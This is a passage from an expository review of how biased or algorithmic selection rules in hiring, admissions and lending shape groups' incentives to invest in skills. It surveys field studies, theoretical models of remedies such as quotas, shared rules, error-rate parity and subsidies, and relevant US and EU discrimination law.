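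These results may be better explained by biased managers talking less to minority cashiers than by the cashiers expecting less reward for effort. The cashiers had a reason to work hard, since the chain offered only 30% to 40% of new cashiers another contract, partly on the basis of managers' evaluations. But in a later survey, minority cashiers did not rate biased managers as less likely to recommend them for promotion, and did not report that biased managers disliked them. They were, however, slightly less likely to remember a biased manager, and biased managers less often asked them to do the cleaning, the least popular task. Cashiers in general scanned about 1.5 more items a minute under managers they later remembered.

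Glover and colleagues point out that their method could not detect a loss of skill, because a cashier who had learned less as a result of biased managers would have the same skills under every manager. The study therefore concerns effort at work, not investment before selection.

The study by Glover and colleagues is still relevant to retraining. They suggest that the chain may have set a higher hiring standard for minority applicants because bias lowered the performance of those it employed. This would explain why the minority cashiers it hired performed better than their colleagues when bias was absent. A hiring algorithm trained on the same performance records would probably keep the higher standard.

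### Prizes reserved for younger pupils

Cotton and colleagues came closer to measuring investment before selection. They tested their theory of competition for places with 992 pupils in grades 5 to 8 at ten schools in Utah. The pupils first took a practice version of a national mathematics exam with 25 questions. About two weeks later they took the real exam, and the top 30% in each competition won between $4 and $34. Between the two exams, they could use a website with 125 practice problems, which recorded how long they spent on it.

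The disadvantaged group was the younger grade in each pair, grade 5 or grade 7, whose pupils had studied mathematics for one year less. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to compete either against both grades in their pair or only against their own grade for a proportionate share of the prizes. Pupils' ability and the time and effort studying took were therefore the same on average in both competitions. The table gives the researchers' estimates, adjusted for practice scores and differences between schools.

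| Pupils | Competing against | Used the website | Average study time | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger grade | Both grades | 7% | 3.0 minutes | 8.1 |
| Younger grade | Own grade | 16% | 8.6 minutes | 8.8 |
| Older grade | Both grades | 10% | 4.6 minutes | 8.6 |
| Older grade | Own grade | 14% | 5.1 minutes | 8.5 |

Reserving prizes more than doubled the share of younger pupils who used the website and nearly tripled their average study time. Their scores rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. None of the changes among older pupils was statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that reserving prizes harmed them.

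The study times are better evidence of investment than the scores. The reserved prizes led only about nine more younger pupils in every 100 to use the website. Those nine would have had to gain about 7 points each to produce the whole rise in the average score, and the exam's standard deviation was about 3. Pupils who already used the site may have studied more, and others may have studied elsewhere. But Cotton and colleagues accept that some of the gain may have come from pupils trying harder during the exam, which would raise their scores without adding skill.

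Reserving prizes raised both the benefit of studying and younger pupils' chance of winning, so the experiment can't separate a response to the higher return on studying from a dislike of likely failure. It also gives only weak support to the prediction that the strongest younger pupils would study less, because there were too few pupils to compare levels of ability precisely.

Ten days of revision for a small prize is very different from years of preparation for university. Cotton and colleagues note that the mathematics gap between the school grades in their study was only about 60% of the national gap between Black and White pupils, so discouragement could be greater in real admissions. But their pupils came from similar backgrounds, and differences in schools, families and culture could make the real response larger or smaller.

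### When universities change their admission rules

Changes in affirmative action have let researchers study higher stakes. In 2003, a US Supreme Court ruling allowed universities in three states, including Texas, to consider applicants' race again after a lower court had stopped them. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, found that the return of affirmative action raised the SAT scores of both White and minority students. In Texas, racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications also narrowed.

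Most of the improvement among minority students came from those with above-average test scores, whose return to preparation the policy had raised most. One would expect this pattern if students were responding to the higher return. A general improvement in morale would probably have reached weaker students too.

The gains among White students are harder to explain, though tougher competition could have made some of them work harder. Because of such gains, a change in the gap can be a poor measure of a policy's effect. If the policy raised minority students' scores by 5 points and White students' by 3, the gap would narrow by only 2 points. A researcher who assumed that the policy didn't affect White students would miss more than half of its effect on minority students.

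California had moved in the opposite direction. In 1996, its voters approved Proposition 209, which banned racial preferences at the state's public universities, and the University of California first admitted students under the ban in 1998. At UC Berkeley, the admission rate for under-represented minorities fell from 52% in the three years before the ban to 25% in the three years after, while the rate for other applicants fell only from 32% to 28%.

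*The effect of banning affirmative action on human capital accumulation*, by Antonovics and Backes, compares the SAT scores and school grades of college-bound students in California with those in other states, from before California's ban until 2001. It finds little evidence that achievement fell or that the racial gap widened. But two earlier studies it cites, by Furstenberg and by Caldwell, found that such bans widened the gap in test scores.

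Admissions can fall sharply while the return to investing falls much less. In the earlier bell-curve example, if half of a group is qualified and a higher threshold cuts its acceptance rate from 52% to 25%, the return falls from 0.38 to 0.29, or by less than a quarter. Berkeley was also only one campus, and about one in six Californian high school graduates applied to any part of the University of California. Many students in the data therefore had no reason to change how hard they worked.

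Antonovics and Backes (2014), in *The Effect of Banning Affirmative Action on College Admissions Policies*, found that the university's campuses also responded to the ban by reweighting SAT scores, school grades and family background. This offset much, but far from all, of the fall in minority admission rates. The more selective campuses appear to have put less weight on the SAT and more on grades, so a student might sensibly have spent less time on the test and more on schoolwork. The university also expanded its outreach to minority students. The California study therefore estimates the combined effect of several changes, some of which may have encouraged investment.

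Texas had responded to its own ban by guaranteeing a place at a public university to anyone in the top tenth of their high school class. Studies cited by Antonovics and Backes found that some students then moved to weaker schools, where it was easier to rank near the top. These students were responding to the admissions rule, but changing schools did not require them to learn anything.

A policy that makes admission easier can also reduce the return on investment. Cotton and colleagues cite Ferman and Assunção, who found that Black high school students' test scores fell after elite universities in Rio de Janeiro introduced quotas. Cotton and colleagues argue that these quotas mainly affected able Black students, who had been at less of a disadvantage. In the bell-curve example, easing a strict threshold raises the return, but easing it too far lowers it again, so the Texan and Brazilian findings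 could both be right.

The theory is hard to refute, however, if researchers work out whether the return rose or fell only after seeing what students did. A fair test has to estimate the change in each group's return first. The Texas study comes closest, because it links the gains to the students whose return the policy raised most.

Some null results may also be false negatives. Antonovics and Backes found that SAT scores varied a lot from year to year even in states that had not changed their policies, so a modest effect in California would have been hard to detect. Their data end four years into the ban, and they expect the long-run effects to be larger, because students can try harder for a test within months, but their accumulated knowledge takes years to change.

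That delay also matters when studying the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against explicit racial preferences in US college admissions. The first students to spend all four years of high school under the ruling will graduate in 2027, so earlier results can show only part of its effect on preparation. Nine states had already banned affirmative action at their public universities. Students in those states could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because the ruling also applied to private universities there.

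### Capable students who did not apply

People may also decide not to apply because of what they learn about their chances. More than 40% of US high school students have access to Naviance, a tool that shows the grades, test scores and admission results of earlier applicants from their school. For each college, it marks the average grades and scores of those who got in.

Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues (2023), in *Showing high-achieving college applicants past admissions outcomes increases undermatching*, studied about 70,000 applicants from 220 public high schools that adopted Naviance at different times. Undermatching means applying only to colleges that are less selective than a student's test scores would justify. Among roughly 17,000 students with the highest scores, undermatching rose from 15% in the year before their school adopted the tool to 24% afterwards. After adoption, the most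 selective colleges on these students' lists also spent less on teaching and had slightly lower graduation rates.

The effect was largest among students near the bottom of this high-scoring group. Tomkins and colleagues suggest that these students saw that their scores were below the average for admitted applicants and concluded they had little chance. But about half of the students a college admits score below its average. If the ten students a college admitted from a school had test scores from 28 to 34, with an average of 31, an applicant with a 30 would be well within that range, even though the chart showed her below the average.

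The tool also seems to have helped some students. Tomkins and colleagues found that students applied to about one more college on average. They also cite Mulhern's research in one school district, where Naviance led more students, particularly Black, Hispanic and lower-income students, to attend four-year colleges.

The main comparison is between earlier and later students at the same schools, so other changes over those years could explain part of the rise in undermatching. The data also cover only applications made through the Common Application, a shared online form. A student who applied directly to a selective college could wrongly appear to have undermatched.

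This study measured where students applied, not what they learned. The students it followed already had high test scores, and the tool changed their beliefs about their chances of admission without changing how colleges judged them. A younger student who ruled out selective colleges might take fewer advanced courses, but the researchers did not test this. Even so, the result suggests that publishing an algorithm's past decisions may not restore investment, because people can misread accurate figures.

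### How far the evidence applies to algorithms

None of these field studies documents a selection algorithm changing how much a group invests. They concern human managers, contest rules, admissions policies and a tool that informs applicants. Cowgill's study of bail hearings involves an algorithm, but it doesn't examine a change in the reward for preparation. Tomkins and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had proposed many ways to measure an algorithm's fairness but had paid comparatively little attention to how people respond to algorithms.

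How much of the other evidence applies to selection algorithms depends on why people responded. The French cashiers probably worked less hard because biased managers talked to them less. A screening algorithm does not supervise anyone, so it would not have this effect itself, although it could learn from records that the managers had distorted. The mathematics contest is a closer match, because an algorithm that ranks applicants for a fixed number of places creates the same kind of competition. But each pupil received a sheet with the prizes, the number of rivals and the spread of their practice scores. Job applicants rarely know anything like this about the software that ranks them.

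Admission rules are also much more visible than most algorithms. Between July 1996 and July 2001, the *Los Angeles Times* mentioned Proposition 209 in over 900 articles. When a company refits its hiring model, applicants may not hear of it, so a change in an algorithm may affect investment less than an equally large change in a public rule.

An algorithm could have a larger effect if many institutions use it and people understand what it rewards. A cashier who works under a biased manager on Monday may have a fairer one on Tuesday, and a student whom one university underrates can apply to another. But if every employer in an industry uses the same screening software, applicants cannot escape its errors by applying elsewhere.

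A direct test would need a change in an algorithm that alters the return on investment for some people but not others. Suppose a credit-scoring company begins to count rent payments, and lenders in different regions adopt the new score at different times. Paying rent on time then becomes more valuable for people with few loans on file, while people with long credit histories gain little. Researchers could check whether the first group's rent payments improve relative to the second's in regions that have adopted the score, and compare the result with regions that have not. They would need rent records from before the change, including those of people who never applied for a loan. Otherwise, a change in who applies could look like a change in behaviour.

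Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose a rule change cuts the share of people who invest from 40% to 30% among those who know about it. Even in a randomised trial, researchers would need about 350 people under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If only one person in five knew about the change, the overall share would fall by only 2 percentage points, and the trial would need more than 9,000 people under each rule. A smaller study that found no effect would not show that the algorithm was harmless.

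## Choosing a remedy

In the example where test results are pass, unclear or fail, employers hire Blues with unclear results and reject Greens with the same results. The return to investment is therefore 0.8 for Blues and 0.4 for Greens, and 80% of Blues but 40% of Greens invest. An institution or a government could try to close the gap by changing the selection rule, the reward for being accepted or the cost of investing. Some of these remedies can widen the gap, depending on why the return is low.

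### Requiring equal acceptance rates

Employers hire 84% of Blues and 16% of Greens, so the most direct remedy is a law that requires equal rates. Suppose only one applicant in ten is Green. The cheapest way to comply is then to keep hiring 84% of Blues and raise the Greens' rate to match. But only 52 of every 100 Greens pass or get an unclear result, so employers must also hire 32 who fail. A qualified Green is now certain to get a job and an unqualified one has a 73% chance, so the return to investment drops to 0.27. Fewer Greens in the next cohort invest, employers have to accept more failing scores to reach 84%, and the return drops again. The Greens' qualification rate settles at 20%, half its level before the law.

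In *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*, Coate and Loury describe employers in this position as patronizing the disadvantaged group. They find that requiring equal rates is certain to end employers' low opinion of a group in some circumstances, but in others, which they consider equally plausible, the low opinion survives or gets worse. They add that if one group starts with a real disadvantage, equal rates can widen the gap in performance.

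The example also has a good outcome under the law. If 80% of Greens were qualified, employers could hire 84% of them on the same terms as Blues. But this outcome is fragile. If the qualified share fell to 79%, employers would have to hire a few people who failed, the return would drop to 0.76, and the qualified share would keep falling until it reached 20%.

A lower target avoids the trap. The table compares a required rate of 84% with one of 67%, which is four-fifths of the Blues' rate.

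| Cohort | Greens qualified, 84% required | Greens qualified, 67% required |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 40% | 40% |
| First to respond | 27% | 55% |
| Second | 22% | 72% |
| Third | 20% | 80% |

With the lower target, employers accept all the unclear results but only some of the failing ones, so Greens still benefit from investing. By the third cohort, employers would hire 84% of Greens by choice, and the law could lapse. In this example, any required rate from 25% to just under 75% eventually has the same result. The example is therefore an argument only against quotas set too high for the number of people who are qualified at the start.

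The choice of remedy also depends on the relative size of the groups. If Greens were half of all applicants, employers would lose more by hiring so many who failed than by turning away some good Blues. They would instead lower the Blues' rate to 52% and accept only passes and unclear results from Greens. In the next cohort, 80% of Greens but only 55% of Blues would invest. The two groups would then take turns investing less, with a smaller gap each time, until both were near 80%. Employers would choose this remedy if Greens made up between about 19% and about two-thirds of applicants.

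To set a safe target, a regulator would need to know how many members of each group get each test result and how many would invest under the new rule. A fall in the share of newly hired Greens who turn out to be qualified would be a sign that the target is failing. In the example, that share drops from 48% in the first year of the 84% rule to 24% in the end. Acceptance rates alone would not reveal the failure, since the law keeps them equal.

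### Requiring equal rates only at the entry stage

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reach a more favourable conclusion about a similar policy. In their model, workers start in temporary jobs, such as internships, and later compete for permanent ones. Firms must hire the same share of each group into the temporary jobs. They can fill the permanent jobs as they like, and they choose workers with good records.

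The groups have the same range of ability, but investing is harder for members of the group with the worse reputation, possibly because they grow up with fewer resources. A group's reputation depends on how many of its members have recently done well at work. To hire the same share of both groups, firms at first require less investment from the disadvantaged one. Its most able members get hired, some of them do well, and the group's reputation improves. That makes investing easier for the next generation, so firms can require more. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge on the same reputation, after which firms would hire equal shares without being told to.

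Two features of this model keep the policy from being patronizing. At the entry stage, firms see how much each worker has invested, so they can lower the amount they require without hiring anyone who has invested nothing. Workers also start in a temporary job, and their later rewards depend on performance. This second feature would greatly increase the Greens' return to qualifying. Suppose the rule requiring an 84% rate applied only to internships worth 0.3, and only interns who proved to be qualified got a permanent job worth another 0.7. A qualified Green would be sure of the full reward of 1, while an unqualified one could expect 0.22. The return to qualifying would be 0.78 instead of 0.27, even though employers still had to take interns who failed the test.

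Hu and Chen also prove that their policy leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than under either group-blind hiring or statistical discrimination, but only while firms want more skilled workers than they can find. Otherwise, some members of the advantaged group may lose places. The result is theoretical and depends on reputation actually lowering costs. The experimental evidence is less encouraging, because most of the gap returned in the laboratory game once firms stopped receiving a bonus for hiring purple workers.

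An institution that tries this approach needs a good measure of job performance. If biased managers write the reviews, as they may have done at the French grocery chain, the second stage will undo the first. The sign of failure would be equal entry rates followed by unequal promotion among people who did equally good work.

### Using one rule for both groups

Employers can treat Greens and Blues differently only because they know who belongs to which group. Under a group-blind rule, they would have to accept either all applicants with unclear results or none of them. Accepting them all is worthwhile if at least half of all applicants are qualified. With 40% of Greens and 80% of Blues qualified, this holds if Greens are no more than three-quarters of applicants. The return for Greens then rises to 0.8 without making Blues worse off, and 80% of both groups invest in the next cohort.

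If Greens are more than three-quarters of applicants, employers will reject everyone's unclear results. The Blues' return drops to 0.4, and both groups end up with a qualification rate of 40%. The groups are then equal, but no Green is better off. An institution needs to know each group's size and qualification rate before it switches to a shared rule. If both groups' rates start to fall, the shared rule is too strict.

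A shared rule also cannot correct a difference in costs. If the Greens' costs ran from 0 to 2.5 instead of 0 to 1, only 32% of them would invest under the lenient rule. The same problem arises in Hu and Chen's model, which is why group-blind hiring leaves a permanent gap there.

Deleting group membership from the data does not guarantee a group-blind rule. Suppose Greens and Blues live in different postcodes. An algorithm trained without the group label would still learn that applicants with unclear results are 67% likely to be qualified if they come from Green postcodes and 92% likely if they come from Blue ones, so it would still reject Greens with unclear results.

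*Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a way round this called "common identity". The institution keeps the group label in the training data. For each applicant, the algorithm makes one prediction as if the person were Green and another as if the person were Blue, and the institution takes a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, everyone with an unclear result gets a score of about 80%, whatever their group or postcode. The weights must be the same for every applicant, because if they followed the mix of groups in each postcode, the average would equal the prediction the algorithm made without the label.

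A regulator can inspect an algorithm's predictions, so it could impose such a rule on an algorithm but not on a human recruiter, whose beliefs are hidden. Zhu proves that in Coate and Loury's model the rule removes every outcome in which identical groups face different standards. He also finds that it still works fairly well when the training data are unrepresentative or the outcome labels are biased. However, the rule does not ensure that the shared standard is good. If employers can choose the cut-off and Greens are 80% of applicants, both groups will still end up at 40%.

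### Equalising error rates

Another common proposal is to require the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. If a place is worth the same to everyone, this also makes the return to investment equal across groups. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* proves that, under some conditions, even a planner who doesn't care about fairness would choose equal error rates.

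The paper's example is a court that wants to minimise crime. People in one group may have worse job prospects and so more reason to break the law, but the evidence is equally reliable for both groups. The court deters crime best by making the chance of conviction as different as possible for the guilty and the innocent, so it should convict whenever the evidence would be more likely if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. That standard does not depend on the group's crime rate, so it is the same for everyone. Counting a defendant's group as evidence would often make individual verdicts more accurate. But people cannot change their group, so punishing them for it gives them no reason to obey the law.

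The same reasoning favours accepting unclear results from both Greens and Blues, since qualified people get them 60% of the time and unqualified people 20%. Both groups would then have the highest possible return, 0.8. A law that required only equal error rates would not guarantee this, because employers could also comply by rejecting everyone's unclear results. The law would also have to specify how high the true positive rate or how low the false positive rate should be.

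The best rule can also look biased under a standard economic test. When employers first accept unclear results from Greens, those Greens are 67% likely to be qualified, compared with 92% for Blues. A regulator who compared how well the people who only just got in performed would conclude that employers were favouring Greens. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* argues that, in its model, comparing error rates would be a better test, and an easier one because the regulator would not have to identify who only just got in. The regulator would still need to know how rejected applicants would have performed.

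Equal error rates are a worse target when the scores are noisier for one group. In the bell-curve example, at a threshold of 0.5, the true and false positive rates are 69% and 31% for the group with more accurate scores and 60% and 40% for the other. An institution can equalize these rates by replacing about 48% of its decisions about the first group with coin tosses, but that cuts the first group's return from 0.38 to 0.20 without raising the second's. A remedy that lowers one group's return and raises no other group's has failed, and the institution should improve the measurement instead.

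An audit of error rates can also miss people whom the algorithm never assesses. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* considers police who stop members of some groups more often than others. The hiring equivalent is a recruiter who forwards every Blue application to the algorithm but only half of the Green ones. Even if the algorithm then treats both groups alike, Greens get half the return on becoming qualified that Blues do, because half the time their qualifications make no difference. To detect this, the auditor has to include everyone who applied when calculating error rates.

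### Giving each group its own rule

Separate rules keep the Greens at 40%, but they can solve the problem in the coaching example, where a score of 80 in the coached group is equivalent to a score of 40 in the other. With thresholds of 80 and 40, the institution judges both groups correctly, and 60% of each group invests. The institution's gain per 200 applicants rises to 120, from 55 or 67 under the two stable shared rules. Liu and colleagues prove that when each group has a perfect rule of its own, no group has a lower qualification rate under separate rules than under a shared one, and at least one group has a higher rate if no single rule is perfect for everyone.

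Real scores are rarely that good. In Liu and colleagues' simulation with overlapping credit scores, switching to separate rules raised the qualification rates of the White and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups. The changes were less than 3 percentage points when investment costs were evenly spread. They were much larger when the researchers clustered costs around two values, which let a group settle at either a high or a low rate. This version included only the Asian and Hispanic groups, and if the initial rate was too low or too high, separate rules left one of them investing far less than under a shared rule.

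Under a shared rule, a group with a low qualification rate benefits from the other group's better record, as Greens do when employers cannot tell them from Blues. A separate rule removes that benefit. Whether it is still worthwhile depends on whether the score means different things in the two groups.

To choose between a shared rule and separate rules, an institution should compare the scores of qualified people in the two groups, then do the same for unqualified people. If the scores match, as they do for Greens and Blues, the groups can share a rule. If qualified people in one group score lower, separate rules may help. Comparing the performance of people with the same score is not enough. Among people with unclear results, Greens and Blues perform differently because fewer Greens have invested, even though the test works equally well for both groups.

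If the institution adopts separate rules, it should watch for the loop from the college example, in which the threshold for one group keeps rising while that group's qualification rate falls. The institution's accuracy figures may look fine while this happens.

### Attaching different rewards to the same decision

Equal returns do not produce equal investment if costs differ. Suppose the Greens' costs run from 0 to 1.5 and employers accept everyone's unclear results. The return is 0.8 for both groups, but only 53% of Greens invest. Hired Greens are also less likely to be qualified than hired Blues (85% compared with 95%).

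When groups have different qualification rates, an imperfect algorithm cannot have both equal error rates and the same share of qualified people among those it accepts from each group. Computer scientists long regarded this conflict as unavoidable. Penn and Patty, in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point out that qualification rates depend on incentives. In their solution, the institution first equalises the error rates, if necessary by making some decisions at random. It then adjusts the reward for each group until the same share of both invests. In the example, a job worth 1.5 to Greens and 1 to Blues would lead 80% of each group to invest.

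The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for different people. Penn and Patty prove that this is unavoidable if one group has higher costs across the board. If the groups' costs differ but neither group's are higher across the board, there may be a single reward at which equal shares of both invest.

A remedy can also equalize investment by lowering the higher rate. Cutting the Blues' reward to 0.67 would lower their investment rate to 53%, the same as the Greens', and would satisfy both statistical tests just as well. Penn and Patty therefore also require that the rule not leave any group investing less than it would with no incentive. This cut would still meet that condition, so an institution should also check that equality comes from a rise in the lower rate.

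The main practical difficulty is that the institution must know how costs are distributed in each group. A university could start by offering larger grants to applicants with lower family incomes and see how applicants respond. Penn and Patty cite means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income as existing policies of this kind.

### Choosing what the algorithm should maximise

*Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) gives an example in which making an algorithm as accurate as possible would be the wrong way to avoid these problems. Being accepted is worth 5, the average cost of investing is 0.75, and scores follow the same bell curves as before. The designer knows how people will respond and announces the rule in advance.

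| Rule | Accepts scores | Share who invest | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary rule | Above −0.1 | 81% | 78.7% |
| Most accurate rule | Below −1.4 | 13% | 80.1% |

The most accurate rule is accurate because it discourages people from becoming qualified. It accepts about 7% of people, almost all of them unqualified. The rule raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points but deprives the population of most of its skills.

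No sensible college would publish such a rule, but an automated system that tested many rules and kept the most accurate might select one. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty show that a designer with the same goal for two groups can encourage investment by one and discourage it by the other. They also find that if people can raise their scores by cheating, the best rule may reward only a middle band of scores.

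The remedy is to design the algorithm to maximize the number of qualified people instead of accuracy. A designer with that goal would never choose a rule that penalized investment. Institutions that keep accuracy as the goal should check that a higher score never lowers a person's chance of acceptance in any group, and should be suspicious if accuracy improves while the qualification rate falls.

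### Subsidising investment

A subsidy makes investing cheaper without changing the selection rule. Suppose a government pays 0.15 to every Green who invests. Investing is then worth 0.55 even if employers reject unclear results, so 55% of Greens invest, which is above the 50% at which employers accept unclear results. If employers update their beliefs and the next cohort learns of the change, the return rises to 0.8 and 80% of Greens invest without any subsidy. Subsidizing the first cohort costs 8.25 per 100 Greens, of which 6 goes to people who would have invested anyway.

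Employers have to notice the change, which they can see in the test results because 22 Greens in every 100 now pass instead of 16. But if they move their estimate only halfway towards each new figure, it rises from 40% to 47.5% after one cohort, and they keep the strict rule. If the subsidy stopped there, the Greens would go back to 40%. A second subsidised cohort would raise the estimate to just over 51%, enough for employers to drop the strict rule.

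A temporary subsidy works only if the higher investment rate would last after the subsidy ends. With costs from 0 to 2.5, only 32% of Greens would invest even under the lenient rule. Employers would soon reject unclear results again, and the rate would fall back once the subsidy ended. To keep the rate at 50%, the government would have to pay a permanent subsidy of 0.45 to every Green who invested. Before starting, it should find out how many people would invest if selection were fairer, perhaps through a trial with a few employers who agree to accept unclear results.

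Coate and Loury suggest rewarding workers directly for advancing, which they consider more reliable than pushing employers to promote them. In the example, a bonus of 0.25 for every Green who gets the job would be just enough. A qualified Green has a 40% chance of collecting it under the strict rule, so the return rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Unlike a quota set at the Blues' rate, the bonus gives employers no reason to hire people who fail. Yang's "No Risk" treatment gives some experimental support for raising the return, though it also removed risk.

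A subsidy should pay for learning the skill rather than for test coaching, because coaching can backfire if the institution responds by raising its threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that lowering a group's investment costs always creates an equilibrium with a higher qualification rate. They do not prove that the group will reach that equilibrium, which may be unstable.

Subsidies for one group can also reduce investment in others, as large subsidies for the Black group did in Liu and colleagues' simulation. This can happen when the groups share a rule that suits only one of them. In the earlier example with a written and a practical score, a group with costs from 0 to 2.5 ended up at 16%, while the other was at 80%. If a subsidy brought the first group's costs down to between 0 and 1.5, its rate would rise to 27% under the existing rule. The subsidy would also create a second stable outcome,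 in which the institution used the rule that suited the first group, and the rates were 53% for that group and 40% for the other. Reaching this outcome would take a further push, such as a bad year for the advantaged group, and would halve that group's rate. An institution that subsidises one group should therefore keep measuring the others, and could avoid the conflict by collecting information that identifies qualified people in both groups.

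### Accepting people who are likely to improve

Jabbari and Wang's long-term policy is to accept anyone whose score should rise on average, even at an initial loss. Suppose a lender gains 1 when a loan is repaid and loses 4 on a default, while the borrower's score rises by 10 points after repayment and falls by 20 after a default. On average, the lender makes money only on borrowers who are more than 80% likely to repay, but a borrower's score rises if the chance is above 67%. Under the policy, the lender also accepts borrowers between 67% and 80%, many of whom will become profitable customers.

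The policy applies the same test to both groups, so it narrows a gap only to the extent that the disadvantaged group has people in this range. Someone with a 60% chance of repaying gets no loan, because borrowing would lower their score by 2 points on average. Jabbari and Wang's guarantees therefore allow for a gap that comes from people whom lending would not help. Their proof for loans assessed one at a time assumes that accepted borrowers rarely fail to repay. However, the policy did well in a simulation that broke one of their other assumptions.

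A lender needs to know how a loan changes the prospects of each kind of borrower, and must be able to bear losses for several years. The first sign of trouble would be more defaults than predicted, and falling scores, among borrowers the lender accepted at an expected loss.

### What the law allows

Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union focuses on how institutions treat people and on the results. It does not directly test whether a rule gives each group the same reason to invest, so a remedy can improve incentives to invest and still be illegal.

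Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991 it has expressly forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs on those grounds. Employers therefore cannot set separate thresholds for most hiring tests, or adopt quotas they could meet only by lowering the cut-off for one group. The Supreme Court upheld some voluntary affirmative-action plans in 1979 and 1987, but its 2023 decision against racial preferences in college admissions has made such plans riskier. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars separate rules by race or sex, except in special-purpose credit programmes that meet regulators' standards.

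EU law permits more of what it calls positive action. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice allowed public employers to prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented, provided they considered each candidate's circumstances. In 2000 it rejected a scheme that preferred less qualified candidates. A rule that broke ties in favour of Greens might therefore be lawful, but hiring Greens who failed the test over Blues who passed would not be.

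A group-blind rule is legally the safest choice in both the US and the EU, but it can still be illegal. Under Title VII, a neutral test that screens out one group much more than another can be illegal unless the employer shows that the job requires it, and EU law has a similar ban on indirect discrimination. In April 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not change the statute, and workers can still sue. Choosing a group-blind rule partly because its error rates are similar across groups is easier to defend than changing individual scores. Zhu's method is harder to classify, because it uses group data to build a score but then applies that score to everyone in the same way.

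Institutions also need data on group membership to check any of this. EU data-protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, but the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use it under strict safeguards to detect and correct bias.

Paying people differently for the same job because of their race or sex is illegal in both the US and the EU, so employers cannot use Penn and Patty's second step in that form. Scaling a grant to family income is generally lawful. The same distinction applies to subsidies. Title VII covers employers' training programmes, so a US employer that reserved places for one race would face a serious legal risk, while one that offered them to everyone from poor districts would face less. EU law is more permissive here too, and in 2000 the Court of Justice accepted a German scheme that reserved at least half of certain training places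 for women.

Jabbari and Wang's policy does not depend on group membership, but it may conflict with consumer protection law. US mortgage lenders and EU consumer lenders must check that borrowers can repay, which limits their ability to make loans they expect to lose money on. Enforcement and case law in all these areas can change quickly, so an institution should check the current position before it adopts a rule that uses group membership.
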